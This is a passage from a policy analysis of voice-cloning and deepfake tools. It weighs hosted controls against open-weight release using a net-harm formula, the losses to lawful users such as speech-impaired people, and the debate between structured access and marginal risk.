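Almost none of the conditions hold for an organized fraud group. A pupil may want only one image, but a fraud group makes thousands of calls, so a day spent setting up a free model adds almost no time per call. Only one member needs the skill to install the model, because the others can then use it.

Open models still have some weaknesses for this purpose. A sample taken from a relative's social media is likely to be an everyday recording, and ZONOS3-Mini makes about 50% more word errors than Cartesia on such recordings. The scammer also can't delete a bad sentence on a live call. But a poor phone line and a frightening story would hide many mistakes.

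The more important uncertainty is whether fraudsters need a clone. Even if they do, restricting only hosted tools would prevent little fraud, because they can switch to free ones.

Political operations vary more. A working blocklist might have stopped or delayed the Biden robocall, which was made with a commercial service, but a state agency can run its own models. Politicians are also easy to clone because anyone can find hours of clean recordings of their speech, and the free model did best on that kind of audio.

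Political operations, unlike fraud groups, have a deadline. A fake is much less useful the day after an election, so even a short delay can prevent harm. But the average share of fakes blocked can be misleading, because a control that blocks 70% of political fakes may still let through the only one that would have changed anything.

### Why supply is easier to control before release

The number of supply points depends on when somebody intervenes. Before release, a small number of developers decide what everyone else can download, because few people have the resources to train a strong model. Zyphra, for example, used 6.1 million hours of recorded speech and a cluster of specialized processors.

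Withholding voice cloning helps only if nearly all developers do it. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten would do so would be 35%. Microsoft and Mistral published speech models without the part that copies a new voice, but Zyphra published everything, including its training code.

Image tools for sexual deepfakes are somewhat easier to control because regulators have fewer companies to deal with. Most of the supply that Kamachee and colleagues found came from a few open models and a few sites.

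Zyphra's tests show how quickly a better model can replace a withdrawn one. Across all the languages and recordings, the larger VibeVoice model scored 76.1 for likeness, while ZONOS3-Mini, which is about an eighth of the size, scored 81.2.

### What lawful users would lose

Preset voices are a cheap replacement for most lawful users, but not for three groups.

People who have lost their speech need their own voice every day for the rest of their lives. Someone who speaks 5,000 words a day through a device would generate about 900,000 characters a month, which would cost between $9 and $90 at the prices on the leaderboard. A model on the person's own phone costs nothing per word, works without a connection and keeps private conversations off a company's servers. It also keeps working if a company closes, as PlayHT reportedly did. Gated access through hospitals could help patients get a voice,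 but they would still depend on the provider.

Dubbing studios need to reproduce an actor's voice in another language. A large studio has contracts with its actors and can easily prove consent, so it should pass vetting with little trouble. A small one may struggle with an application process designed for large customers, and OpenAI's limit of 20 custom voices could be too low for a single series. Mistral's free model wouldn't work for dubbing, because its license rules out commercial use and its voices are fixed.

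Researchers who build detectors need large numbers of fakes from the tools that criminals use, including open ones. A hosted service may forbid bulk cloning or replace its model without notice, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. With open weights, a researcher can test the same model years later. A provider could meet part of this need by keeping old versions available to vetted researchers, but it would decide who counts as a researcher.

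These losses affect relatively few people, but they can be large for each of them. A restriction that removes cloning from general products but leaves a workable route for patients, studios and researchers would cause much smaller losses than one that removes it for everyone.

### Applying the formula

The formula for net harm prevented, B × r × (1 − s × h), shows how much the type of user matters. All the inputs below are assumptions. B is 100 units of harm. A hosted control blocks 70% of uses, while withdrawing files that people have already copied blocks only 10%. That 10% would result if people who already had the files caused 60% of future harm, and copies allowed three-quarters of the remaining harm to go ahead. Casual users resemble the pupil, and determined users resemble the fraud group.

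| Restriction | Users | r | s | h | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted control | Casual | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 51.1 |
| Hosted control | Determined | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 6.8 |
| Withdrawal of copied files | Casual | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 7.3 |
| Withdrawal of copied files | Determined | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The same hosted control prevents more than seven times as much harm among casual users. Nearly all of that difference comes from s, the share who switch. Raising s alone from 0.30 to 0.95 reduces the harm prevented from 51.1 to 10.2, while raising h alone from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces it only to 50.1.

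The most worthwhile improvement also depends on the users. The next table starts from the hosted control and changes one input at a time by 30 percentage points.

| Change | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 6.8 |
| The control blocks every use | 73.0 | 9.8 |
| Fewer blocked users switch | 70.0 | 26.8 |
| The substitute is less harmful | 57.4 | 26.8 |

A company can reduce harm from casual users most by fixing the weaknesses in its own checks. Even a perfect check prevents only three more units of harm from determined users, because almost all of them switch to an alternative. Harm would fall further if the alternatives became harder to get or less effective, for example because banks stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity.

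Nobody has measured how harm divides between these groups. If casual users cause 80% of the harm, the hosted control prevents 42.2 units overall, compared with 15.7 if they cause 20%. If the control also placed a burden on lawful users equivalent to 20 units of harm, it would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

### Structured access and marginal risk

The dispute over access is partly about these numbers and partly about who has to produce them. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues that developers should let people use a capable model without letting them copy or freely modify it. The developer can then watch for misuse, correct mistakes and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous, but it permanently loses these abilities if it publishes the weights.

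Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a more limited case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release has served software well and remains right for most models, but argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They also argued that developers can get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as research access and staged release.

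Advocates of openness reply that a list of possible misuses proves little. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked for evidence of marginal risk. They argued that before estimating what a release adds, assessors should name the threat, establish what people can already do without open models and consider how well existing defenses work. They also stressed the benefits of openness, including independent research and less concentration of power in a few companies.

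The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar position in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time but did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. Its report concerned "dual-use foundation models", which by definition have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. ZONOS3-Mini has fewer than one billion. The report's conclusion is therefore weak evidence about cloning tools, which can be dangerous at a fraction of that size.

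Under the formula, a new release has little marginal risk when s × h is near 1, so another voice model probably adds little to organized fraud. But Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual deepfakes, so the demand for evidence does not always support release.

The test compares each release with a baseline that earlier releases have already changed, so it misses their combined effect. If ten releases each make fraud 2% easier than it was before, none looks important alone, but together they make it about 22% easier. Advocates of openness can answer that the tenth developer can't undo the first nine releases, and that restricting the tenth would burden lawful users for almost no benefit.

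Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless once a dangerous model exists. They reply that many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little skill, so extra effort still deters them. They also argue that early releases shape what later users and developers treat as normal. Their reasoning is persuasive when applied to minors, but much less so for a fraud group that needs to find only one good model.

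Withholding a model may also delay harm only briefly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published in November, put general-purpose open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and said the methods for making them safe were immature. The gap in the voice ratings is shorter, at about five months. A delay of that length only postpones the harm unless banks and phone companies use it to prepare.

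Lawmakers have started to shift the burden of proof. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The court would examine what the developer did to prevent misuse, and critics would not have to prove that the model increased misuse.

Researchers could use Zyphra's release to measure marginal risk directly. Pindrop traced the Biden call to the software that produced it, and investigators could try to do the same for scam recordings made with ZONOS3-Mini. Researchers would also need to know whether cloned-voice scams as a whole grew faster after November 2026 than before, because scammers who used ZONOS3-Mini might otherwise have used another tool.
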